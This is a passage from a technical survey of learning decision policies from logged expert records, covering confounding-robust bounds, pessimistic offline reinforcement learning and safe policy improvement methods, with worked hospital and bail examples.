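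Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in a sample of 569,256 from 2008 to 2013. Each had heard at least 5,000. He grouped defendants by predicted risk and varied which features could affect the judges' preferences.

| Features allowed to affect preferences | Judges found to make systematic mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

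These figures include a correction for running many tests. They are lower bounds because other judges may make mistakes that the test cannot detect. The claim that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes rests on five of the 25 busiest judges. It also depends on the assumption about preferences, because judges who wanted to punish defendants for their criminal records could fail the test even if they estimated risk perfectly.

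The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges treated too similarly. Rambachan estimated that an algorithm making only those decisions would do at least as well as the judges. The worst-case score, which combines failures to appear with the number of people detained, improved by up to 20%. Replacing the judges entirely could make that score up to 25% worse, depending on how the two measures are weighted.

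### Comparing experts who receive similar cases

Both studies rely on people being assigned to decision-makers almost at random. The same idea could reveal the harm from treatment B in the hospital that does not record frailty. Suppose the hospital randomly assigns half of the patients to a doctor who gives B to 10% of them and half to a doctor who gives B to 30%. Since B lowers everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, the first doctor has a success rate of 59% and the second 57%. Comparing the doctors' success rates therefore correctly suggests that B is harmful, which comparing the treatments' success rates would not.

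This approach needs much more data. With 500 patients per doctor, the two-point difference has a standard error of about three points. The hospital would need about 10,000 patients in total for the difference to be twice its standard error.

Chen and colleagues show what such comparisons can establish when outcomes are missing. In the example with two judges, the lenient judge released 30 more defendants per 100, and three more failed to appear, a rate of 10% for the additional releases. This is the exact rate for all similar defendants only if, among defendants who look alike on paper, any hidden feature that changes how much their release depends on the choice of judge is uncorrelated with risk. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong.

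Without it, the comparison shows only that between 9% and 19% of these defendants would fail to appear. The lower bound comes from the nine failures the lenient judge observed, and the upper bound assumes that the ten defendants who remained in detention would all have failed to appear too. Those ten may be the riskiest, so the failure rate among the other defendants is a poor guide to theirs.

The method fails if assignment is not close to random. Rambachan's checks supported random assignment overall but not for young black defendants. The method can also fail if experts differ in other ways that affect the outcome. A doctor who uses B more often might also follow up more carefully, and the benefit of the follow-up would then be mistaken for a benefit of B. If all doctors treat the same kinds of patients in the same way, the method cannot be used, because it relies on differences between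 doctors.

### Treating agreement as evidence

Agreement among experts may help where they almost never try the alternative. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues developed a method for records in which only one expert assessed each case (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then calculate how much each expert's past decisions influence each prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction does not depend on just one or a few experts, they infer that the experts would agree. The final model learns from the experts' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the others.

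The method was tested on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and an existing model predicts whether a child will later be placed outside the home. Placement is an incomplete measure of risk, because a less drastic intervention is enough to protect some at-risk children. The new method identified such cases significantly more precisely.

The method assumes that when experts agree, they are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may instead share a false belief, and that one usually cannot tell which is true from the data alone. The method is therefore a poor choice for someone who suspects a systematic error.

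*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) develops a test for the narrower question of whether experts know anything relevant that the record omits. The paper also shows that a positive result does not prove that the experts decide well, because they can use valuable information that no algorithm has and still make worse predictions than an algorithm. For instance, a doctor might notice that a patient is frail but greatly overestimate how much frailty matters.

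*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that no test can identify the better informed of two experts when they decide in sequence and nobody observes what the alternatives would have led to. When they decide simultaneously, a test can do so, but only by giving the decision-maker an incentive to choose badly. The results are more encouraging if experts also forecast the consequences of the actions they take. A hospital could therefore learn more from future records by asking doctors to write down the outcome they expect.

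### Limiting the influence of hidden information

If experts do not receive similar cases, an analyst can do a sensitivity analysis by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden information affects the experts' choices and calculating the range of results consistent with that limit.

Kallus and Zhou use a limit called Γ (gamma). The record gives the share of similar patients who received a treatment, which can be written as odds. A share of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The true odds for a particular patient may differ because the doctor knows something about how that patient would respond. The assumption is that

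1/Γ ≤ true odds ÷ recorded odds ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, hidden information has no effect. If Γ is 2, a patient with a recorded 20% chance of receiving B may really have had a chance anywhere from 11% to 33%.

Each patient's weight is one divided by the true chance of receiving the treatment they got. That chance is uncertain, so the weight is too. If p is the recorded chance, the weight can be anywhere from 1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/p − 1). For the patients who received B in the frailty example, p is 0.2, so with Γ = 2 the weight lies between 3 and 9. The worst case for B gives each of its 132 successes a weight of 3 and each of its 68 failures a weight of 9. B's estimated success rate then falls from 66% to 39%. A similar calculation in A's favour raises its rate from 56% to 63%.

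| Γ | Effect of giving everyone B instead of A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 |
| 1.2 | +1.4 to +18.0 |
| 1.5 | −9.6 to +26.8 |
| 2 | −23.6 to +36.5 |

The records therefore support B only if Γ is below about 1.23. The true value in this example is about 1.8, because doctors gave A to 80% of all patients but to 88% of those who would not succeed with it, which raises the odds of receiving A from 4 to 7.3. A hospital that chose Γ = 2 would see that B might be harmful, while one that chose 1.2 would expect a gain of at least 1.4 points but see a loss of ten points.

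Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current guidelines. They prove that, with high probability, this policy is no worse than the baseline apart from an error that shrinks as the record grows. The guarantee requires that the true weights lie within the assumed limits and that every treatment has some minimum chance of being chosen, even given the hidden information. In a study that combined the hormone-therapy data with an artificial treatment benefit, their method improved on the baseline across a range of settings where standard methods would have caused harm.

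The data cannot determine Γ. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing the possible hidden factor with a recorded one, for example by asking whether it could affect treatment as much as age does. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves policymakers to choose Γ based on their prior beliefs. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the doctors who make the decisions. They also suggest reporting the value of Γ at which a conclusion would change, so that readers can judge whether that much hidden influence is plausible.

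When the resulting range is wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until someone collects data that resolve the confounding. A reassuring result can also be wrong if the analysis leaves out the kind of confounding that is present. In the stroke study, a related measure, the E-value, suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain the apparent gain. But it did not cover confounding through the reward, which caused the apparent gain.

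### Small biases over many decisions

Hidden information is more damaging when it affects a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the actions have no effect. Half the patients have a good outlook and half a bad one, and only this determines their outcome. Suppose doctors choose action 1 with probability 55% for patients with a good outlook and 45% for the others, which corresponds to Γ of about 1.5 in Namkoong and colleagues' version of the limit.

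Among patients who receive action 1 once, 55% do well. This rises to 73% among those who receive it five times in a row and 98% among those who receive it 20 times. Even with unlimited data, standard off-policy evaluation would rate always taking action 1 as excellent and never taking it as terrible, although half of the patients would do well under either policy.

Useful bounds are still possible if hidden information affects only one known decision. In emergency treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an unrecorded illness might influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, while their later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Namkoong and colleagues developed bounds for this case and tested them in a sepsis simulator. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics on arrival to about 69% of patients whose hidden outlook was better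 and 31% of those whose hidden outlook was worse, which corresponds to Γ = 5.

In the simulator, giving antibiotics at the start was better. A simple bound supported this conclusion only up to Γ = 1.75, which was too low for the actual confounding, while the new bound supported it up to Γ = 5.6. The new bound assumes that later decisions use only recorded information, so it may be wrong if a doctor keeps responding to the patient's appearance throughout treatment. Estimation also became difficult beyond about ten steps because too few recorded patients had followed the policy being evaluated.

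*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses similar limits for processes without a fixed end. The result is again a range of possible values.

### Decisions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

Some conclusions need no assumption about why outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, consider algorithms that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are. For some existing algorithms, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

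Such a replacement exists only if the observed data rule out the possibility that the existing algorithm already offers the best available compromise. If they do not, the analyst has to assume more. Liu, Molinari and Velez get exact answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, those with missing outcomes are no different from the rest. That assumption fails if doctors decide whom to test by how ill patients look.

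The cardiac-arrest study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to patients with no observed recovery outcome. This lets the study include those patients, but no one can check the judgements against actual outcomes. If the experts are too pessimistic about a certain kind of patient, a model trained on their judgements may be too pessimistic as well.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) instead calculates which missing outcomes would be most useful to collect. It focuses on the average loss in the worst cases, which matters to a hospital more worried about rare disasters than typical results. Because outcomes are observed only for selected patients, the data can only narrow this loss to a range. For a given model and definition of the worst cases, the method estimates how much the range would shrink if the hospital collected more outcomes from each group of patients. Dividing that reduction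 by the cost of collecting them shows where to spend a limited budget first.

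## Penalising choices with little evidence

Even when the records omit nothing important, a learning algorithm can overestimate the value of actions that the experts rarely or never took. Pessimistic methods guard against this by lowering the estimated values of such actions.

### How false values spread

Q-learning, a standard method for finding the best policy, calculates the value of each recorded action from its reward and the largest estimated value of any action in the next state. That largest value may belong to an action that nobody took in that state. A neural network estimates that action's value from what it has learned about others. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

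The mistake spreads to other states. Suppose no policy can earn more than 1 in total, but the network gives an untried action a value of 10. With γ = 0.95, the state before it can get a value of 9.5, and a state ten steps earlier a value of about 6. The learner may then pursue this nonexistent reward even from states with plenty of data. A learner that could act would try the action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot try it.

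Fujimoto and colleagues showed the problem with a simulated hopping robot. They trained two learners with the same algorithm on the same growing dataset, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, they trained a learner on a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

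*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure on Atari video games. When all the data came from one policy, the algorithms of the time did worse than that policy.

### Choosing the highest lower bound

For a problem with a single decision, Jiang and Xie describe the pessimistic rule in three steps:

1. Estimate the average reward of each action.
2. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for actions with fewer records.
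3. Choose the action with the highest remaining value, called its lower confidence bound.

Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin for any reward between 0 and 1. With K actions and n records of a particular action, the margin is

√(ln(K/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the K bounds is too high. The table applies this to treatments A, B and C, with δ = 0.05.

| Treatment | Patients | Recovery rate | Margin | Lower bound |
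|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 890 | 0.600 | 0.048 | 0.552 |
| B | 100 | 0.750 | 0.143 | 0.607 |
| C | 10 | 0.800 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

The rule picks B. Treatment C has the highest average but the lowest bound, so a few lucky recoveries are not enough to select it.

The margin also grows with the number of options, K. If the hospital had 100 rare treatments with ten patients each, K would be 102 instead of 3. A rare treatment that cured all ten of its patients would then have a bound of 0.38. The bounds for A and B would fall to 0.53 and 0.55, and the rule would still pick B.

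When decisions follow one another, the learner has to apply the penalty before passing values back to earlier states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pessimistic form of Q-learning that does this. For each log entry, it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of times action a has appeared in state s. If the penalties are large enough, the estimated value of every state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value of the policy the method returns.

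### A high floor and a proven improvement

The bound for B is 0.607, but the doctors' current mix of treatments cures 61.7% of patients. If the hospital takes 0.617 as the known value of current practice, it has not shown that B would be better. A rule that requires proof of improvement would therefore reject B, although the pessimistic rule selects it. At the same recovery rate, B's bound would reach 0.617 with about 116 patients instead of 100.

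Pessimism selects the policy with the best guaranteed result, whereas safe policy improvement compares each policy with the experts' own. Confusing the two could do little harm in this example, because switching everyone to B loses at most about one percentage point if the bounds hold, and B's observed rate suggests a gain of 13. The possible loss would be much larger if the experts were very good and every alternative had few records.

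The conclusion about B also depends on the formula for the bound. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it is loose for yes-or-no outcomes. An exact binomial calculation with the same joint confidence gives B a bound of about 0.64, which is above the doctors' average. The hospital should choose its formula before looking at the results, because trying several until the favoured treatment passes would make the true confidence lower than stated.

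Jiang and Xie distinguish these aims by what the learner maximises: the lowest value that a policy might have, or the lowest improvement it might make over a fixed reference policy. If the reference is the doctors' policy, changing nothing guarantees an improvement of zero, while switching to B could lower the value by as much as 0.01. A learner that maximises the lowest improvement therefore keeps the doctors' policy.

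Another possible aim is to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best policy. Suppose treatment X cures between 50% and 60% of patients and treatment Y between 20% and 90%. X has the higher minimum cure rate. But a hospital that gives everyone X could fall 40 percentage points short of the better treatment, and so could one that gives everyone Y. Giving each treatment to half the patients reduces the largest possible shortfall to 20 points.

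### Where different methods apply caution

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers values during training. A common version minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

α × [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions].

The sum runs over all actions in a state. When one Q-value is much higher than the rest, the logarithm of the sum is close to that value, so the penalty discourages high values for actions that are rare in the data. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty.

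The effect is easy to calculate for a single decision with a separate value for each action. If the prediction error is half the mean squared error, the fitted values satisfy

Q(a) = average reward of a − α × (p(a)/μ(a) − 1).

Here μ(a) is the action's share of the data, and p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all actions. Changing α alone can make any of the three treatments rank first.

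| Weight α | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | C |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.51 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 | −0.53 | A |

This penalty depends on how rare an action is, not directly on how uncertain its average is. If the hospital had ten times as many patients, with the same shares and recovery rates, every value in the table would stay the same, but the Hoeffding margin for C would fall from 0.452 to 0.143. A user of conservative Q-learning therefore needs to consider the size of the dataset when choosing α.

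A density filter excludes choices that are rare in the data. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) estimate what share of the data each state-action pair makes up. If the share is below a threshold b, the learner gives the pair a value of zero when calculating the values of earlier states, and the final policy cannot choose it. Zero is pessimistic only if it is the lowest possible value, so rewards that can be negative must first be shifted up to zero or above.

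In the hospital's record of 10,000 patients in four states, a threshold of 0.005 requires 50 patients. The filter would keep B in state 1, where 100 patients received it, but exclude every treatment in state 4, where the most common one was given to only 40.

A third approach is to choose only among actions that the experts were likely to take in the same state. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a model to generate such actions, allows small adjustments to them, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. If outcomes are deterministic, a table-based version is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the record.

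Hospital outcomes vary by chance, so the results of a familiar action can be misleading in a rarely seen state. In state 4, the doctors gave A to 40% of patients, so a rule based only on how often the doctors choose an action would allow A, even though few patients were in that state.

Liu and colleagues tested this weakness on a small problem with rare transitions. As the dataset grew, several existing methods at first became less likely to find the best policy. The larger datasets included a few rare events, and the methods relied on value estimates based on them. The methods improved again with much more data. The density filter, which required about ten observations, found the best policy in this problem and in a combination lock where the data covered the right sequence.

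### Competing with any well-covered policy

The guarantee that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the data cover well has a short proof for a single decision. If all the bounds hold, the chosen action's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the bound of any other action a. The possible shortfall compared with a is therefore at most

true value of a − lower bound of a.

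Large uncertainty about other actions does not affect this limit. A method that picks the action with the highest average lacks this protection, because one badly estimated action can lead it to choose badly.

If A's true recovery rate is 60%, the guarantee limits the shortfall compared with A to 4.8 percentage points. If C's true rate is 80%, the limit compared with C is 45 points. The guarantee is therefore weakest for good treatments that the doctors have hardly tried. If the doctors make systematic errors, these are the treatments a hospital would most like to find. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high.

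For longer sequences, Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function that is reasonably consistent with the data. It scores each policy by the least favourable of these functions and chooses the policy with the highest score. The guarantee again depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, and also on whether the candidates include the right functions.

Pessimism protects against chance errors but not against missing information. In the earlier example where the record omitted frailty, the Hoeffding lower bounds at 95% joint confidence are about 0.56 for B and 0.51 for A. The pessimistic rule therefore picks B, although B was worse for everyone.

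### Two problems where caution fails

Sharma and colleagues built two small problems to test pessimistic methods. They judged each method by the average of its worst 5% of results, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR reveals occasional disasters that an ordinary average can hide.

In one problem, the learner first chooses among three actions. One leads to a "forest" of many states with good outcomes, another to a forest with bad outcomes, and the third to a middle road with safe but mediocre outcomes. The experts nearly always take the middle road, so each state in the good forest appears only a few times in the data, even if the experts have chosen the action that leads there often enough for the learner to judge it.

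Suppose 100 out of 1,000 recorded runs took the good action, and each then landed in one of 50 forest states. Of those 100 runs, 90% ended well, compared with 70% on the middle road. These outcomes are good evidence for the action. But a filter that requires ten visits to a state excludes all 50 forest states, since each was visited only about twice. It gives them a value of zero, so the action that leads to them looks worthless.

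Sharma and colleagues tested a method based on Liu and colleagues' filter, and the method's CVaR stayed low even with relatively large datasets. Lowering the filter's threshold might restore the good action, but it could also let in the dangerous one.

The filter's guarantee still holds here, because it covers only comparisons with policies that mostly stay within the well-recorded pairs. But in the example with 1,000 runs, a policy that always takes the good action visits each forest state ten times as often as that state appears in the data, so its concentrability coefficient is only 10. A policy can therefore have a modest coefficient and still fail a filter based on the frequency of individual states.

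The other problem has ten actions. The best one is rare in the data, and the experts usually take a mediocre one. The remaining eight are dangerous, which is hard to detect from the data. Conservative Q-learning copies the experts' mediocre choice when the penalty is heavy and takes dangerous actions when it is lighter. Similarly, in the problem with three treatments, one weight selected A and another selected C, although an intermediate weight there selected B. A penalty based on rarity cannot separate the best action from the dangerous ones if they are equally rare.

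In Sharma and colleagues' tests, neither conservative Q-learning nor baseline bootstrapping, which falls back on the experts' policy where counts are low, consistently learned a safe policy on this problem. Sharma and colleagues designed both problems to expose weaknesses in methods that compete with their own, so the results do not show how often such failures occur in practice.

### Recent theory and benchmarks

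For problems with a manageable number of states, theorists now have a fairly complete account of what pessimism can achieve. Let S be the number of states, C* the best policy's concentrability coefficient, and ε the acceptable loss. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* proves that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the simple form of pessimistic Q-learning needs

SC* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

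entries. More elaborate versions reduce the power of 1/(1 − γ) from five to three when ε is small enough. With a horizon of 20 steps, this reduces the requirement by a factor of 400. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, because the book also proves a lower limit with the same power of three.

The theory is less complete for neural networks. Pessimistic methods need a reliable margin for every state and action, which Jiang and Xie note is difficult to obtain beyond simple linear models. A common shortcut applies the linear formula to the network's last layer, but this breaks the guarantee. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) similarly notes that its own penalty is a valid lower confidence bound only if a separate calibration result holds. Users of such methods should therefore not treat the output as a 95% guarantee without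 further evidence.

Another common approach penalises differences between the new policy's action probabilities and the experts'. Jiang and Xie warn that this penalty only weakly constrains long sequences of actions. Even if no action becomes more than 1.5 times as likely at any step, a particular sequence of 20 actions can become over 3,000 times as likely.

Some researchers have argued for as little pessimism as possible, so that policies work better in new situations. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of the penalties matters more than their size. Subtracting the same amount from every action's value, however large, does not change which action is best. But suppose two wards treat the same kind of patient, and doctors have given treatment B to 100 patients in the first ward and ten in the second. A penalty based on counts makes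 B look worse in the second ward, although the ward has no effect on recovery.

Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide neural networks, mild asymmetric penalties can lead to much worse results in new situations than very large symmetric ones. They also trained ordinary networks to control a simulated arm from four positions around a circle, then tested them from other positions. Performance stayed close to the best possible with symmetric penalties, even when these were about ten times the maximum return, but fell as asymmetric penalties grew.

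Recent benchmark results for medical decisions are hard to interpret because the benchmark lacks evidence about rare treatments. Alif and colleagues evaluated policies on ICU-Sepsis under different assumptions about treatments with too few records. The table shows the percentage of patients who survive. "Restricted" policies cannot choose treatments with too few records. Implicit Q-learning learns values using only recorded actions.

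| Policy | If rare treatments are fatal | If they match the average of common ones | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best restricted policy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| BCQ, restricted | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning, restricted | 79.1% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Implicit Q-learning, unrestricted | 78.0% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning, unrestricted | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
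| Clinicians | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |

Under the benchmark's default assumption, shown in the middle column, all the learned policies in the table do slightly better than the clinicians. But the clinicians use at least one rare treatment in nearly half of all cases. If those treatments were very beneficial, the clinicians' survival rate could be as high as 89.2%, above the best restricted policy's. The benchmark cannot show that any of these policies beats the clinicians without an assumption about rare treatments.

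Alif and colleagues also compared policies from 20 methods, each trained on 50 datasets of 10,000 simulated patients. Among pairs in which at least one policy might use a rare treatment, the data were enough to settle only 6.6% of comparisons without further assumptions. Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones raised the share to 46.3%. Allowing rare treatments a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit reduced it to 24.9%.

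The approach was tested on a sepsis simulator with known dynamics. None of the 152,237 comparisons it classed as settled was wrong when it used the exact dynamics of the well-recorded treatments. When those dynamics had to be estimated from data, as they are in a real benchmark, about one in ten was wrong.

The benchmark also cannot measure what a policy loses by being pessimistic. It scores rare treatments as either average or fatal, so they never outperform the best common treatment, and a policy loses nothing by avoiding them. In a real hospital, a rare treatment might be one that doctors have wrongly neglected.

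## Keeping the experts' policy where counts are low

A pessimistic method lowers its estimates of actions with few records, so it may reject a rare treatment that the doctors had good reasons to use. A learner can instead keep the experts' choices where records are few and change only the rest. The best-known method of this kind comes from research on safe policy improvement.

### What safe policy improvement promises

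In symbols, with π_b for the experts' behaviour policy and π for the new one, safe policy improvement with margin ζ and confidence 1 − δ requires

P(V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over chance variation in the logged data. If many hospitals with the same kinds of patients and doctors each learned a policy from their own data, at most a share δ of them would end up with a policy that loses more than ζ.

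Despite the requirement's name, a policy can meet it without improving on the doctors. With a margin of one percentage point, a policy whose cure rate is 0.9 points below the doctors' can meet it. The margin must be zero or less to rule out a loss, and negative to guarantee a gain.

Nobody knows the true values, so researchers consider every environment whose transition probabilities are close enough to the recorded frequencies for chance to explain the difference. This set is large enough to include the real environment with probability 1 − δ, so a policy that loses no more than ζ in every member meets the requirement.

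### Minimising robust baseline regret

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) shows that it is too strict to require the new policy's value in its worst plausible environment to be at least the experts' value in their best one. Suppose a hospital does not know how ill its future patients will be. Its doctors might cure anywhere from 50% to 70% of them, and a new policy would cure five percentage points more in every case. The test rejects the new policy because its worst case, 55%, is below the doctors' best case, 70%. It would also reject the doctors' policy as a replacement for itself, since 50% is below 70%.

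Petrik and colleagues instead compare each candidate policy with the experts' policy in every plausible environment, and choose the one whose smallest improvement is largest. In the example, the new policy has a guaranteed gain of five points. Keeping the experts' policy gives an improvement of zero, so the chosen policy is never worse than the experts' as long as the plausible environments include the real one.

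The best policy may be randomized. In one of their examples, a new action gains 1 over the baseline in one plausible environment and nothing in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average gain of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Even finding the worst environment for a single policy is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm assumes that the recorded results of the experts' own actions are exact. This is reasonable for an action that the experts take thousands of times. But as Laroche and colleagues point out, if the experts take every action at least occasionally, the assumption removes all uncertainty and the algorithm treats the whole record as exact.

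### The count threshold

Laroche and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting which policies the learner may consider. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), has five steps:

1. Count how often each action a appears in each state s, and mark every pair with fewer than N∧ entries as uncertain.
2. Use the record to estimate the average reward and the next-state probabilities for each pair. Start with the experts' policy.
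3. Calculate the action-values of the current policy in this estimated model.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability that the experts gave it. Give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

The repetition matters when an early change is worthwhile only if later decisions change too. Laroche and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with the best policy, according to the estimated model, among those that keep the experts' probabilities for uncertain pairs.

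In the original example, treatment C has only ten patients, so with N∧ = 50 it is uncertain and keeps its 1%. Treatment B has 100 patients and a higher recovery rate than A, so it receives the other 99%. The table shows how the result depends on the threshold. The last column assumes that the rates for A and B are right but that C's true recovery rate is only 40%.

| N∧ | A | B | C | Recovery rate if C cures 40% |
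|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 74.7% |
| 200 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 61.3% |

With a threshold of seven, C counts as well sampled and the learned policy gives it to everyone. With a threshold of 200, only A does, so the doctors' mix does not change. The choice of the threshold N∧ is critical because the method does not lower the estimate for an action whose count has just passed it.

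SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well sampled. In the hospital's larger record, a threshold of 50 therefore allows a change only in state 1. If the doctors always make the same mistake in some state, SPIBB's policy will repeat it.

### Letting rare actions become rarer

SPIBB copies the experts' probabilities for uncertain actions exactly, so it keeps taking a rare action even when the few recorded results are terrible. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. They illustrate the difference with a four-action example.

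| Action | Estimated value | Well sampled | Experts | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Both methods limit action 4 to 20%, although it has the highest estimate. The variant also drops action 1, which has the lowest.

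The variant has no safety guarantee, because action 1 may have looked bad only by chance. In most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, however, it was both safer and better than the original, probably because competent experts tend to avoid bad actions, so an action they rarely take is usually worth dropping. When the data came from a random policy, the original did slightly better.

The variant is riskier for someone who suspects a systematic error. In a state where the experts are usually wrong, the rare action may be the correct one, and a few unlucky results would be enough to remove it from the policy. The hospital would then stop collecting evidence about it.

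### Spending an error budget

A fixed threshold treats an action with 49 records very differently from one with 51. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget ε for each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(s, a) measures uncertainty. One of their formulas for it, with S states and A actions, is

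e(s, a) = √(2 ln(2SA/δ) / n(s, a)).

With δ = 0.05, the uncertainty in the example is 0.10 for treatment A, 0.31 for B and 0.98 for C. A budget of 0.1 is enough to move about 24% of patients from A to B, for an estimated gain of 3.6 percentage points. The same budget would move only 9% of them from A to C, for an estimated gain of 1.8 points. The faster of Nadjahi and colleagues' two algorithms moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain per unit of uncertainty, which here is B.

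This soft variant can make small changes where SPIBB would make none, and it did better in Nadjahi and colleagues' experiments. They also claimed to have proved it safe, but Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the proof is invalid.

The proof assumes that the average uncertainty about the actions that follow is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current action, where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.95, this limit is about 1.05. Suppose a state with one action has 100 visits and leads equally often to two other states. Each of those has only about 50 visits, so the uncertainty there is √2, or about 1.41, times as large, which exceeds the limit. In randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no case with a discount factor above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every state-action pair.

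Their corrected version also requires the new policy's actions in every state to be at least as good on average as the experts' own, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the record. The loss is then at most ε × G/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible total reward. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 limits the loss to ten percentage points. The corrected version performed almost as well as the original.

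### How much data the guarantee needs

The original SPIBB method, which copies uncertain actions exactly, does have a valid proof. The proof treats any stretch in which the new policy copies the experts as one long action, whose results appear in the experts' own runs. With probability 1 − δ, the method meets the safety requirement with

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N∧) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)) − estimated gain.

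V_max is the largest possible value, and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the experts in the estimated model. If this gain exceeds the first term, ζ is negative, which proves an improvement.

This rarely happens, because the first term is enormous for any realistic record. Take a problem with 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum value of 1 and 95% confidence. Leaving out the estimated gain, a loss of at most 0.1 requires

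N∧ = 32 / (0.1² × 0.1²) × ln(2 × 100 × 4 × 2¹⁰⁰ / 0.05) ≈ 25 million

observations for every pair that the method may change. Halving the permitted loss would quadruple this number. Even for a single decision among three treatments, the formula requires about 17,500 patients per treatment.

Much of the data requirement comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for an action leading to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by breaking each transition into yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the patient moved to state 1; if not, the next is whether the patient moved to state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so its probabilities are easier to estimate. The questions are used only in the proof, and the algorithm does not change.

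The table shows the number of observations per pair under the original bound and under the simpler of the two new bounds. The settings are the same as in the example above, except for the number of states.

| States | Original bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 million | 4.0 million |
| 100 | 25 million | 5.5 million |
| 1,000 | 226 million | 6.9 million |

The required number of observations per pair now grows with the logarithm of the number of states. This is a large theoretical improvement, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the number is still infeasible. In their example, with 100 states, a discount factor of 0.95 and 90% confidence, even the better of the new bounds requires more than ten million observations per pair.

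### What practice relies on instead

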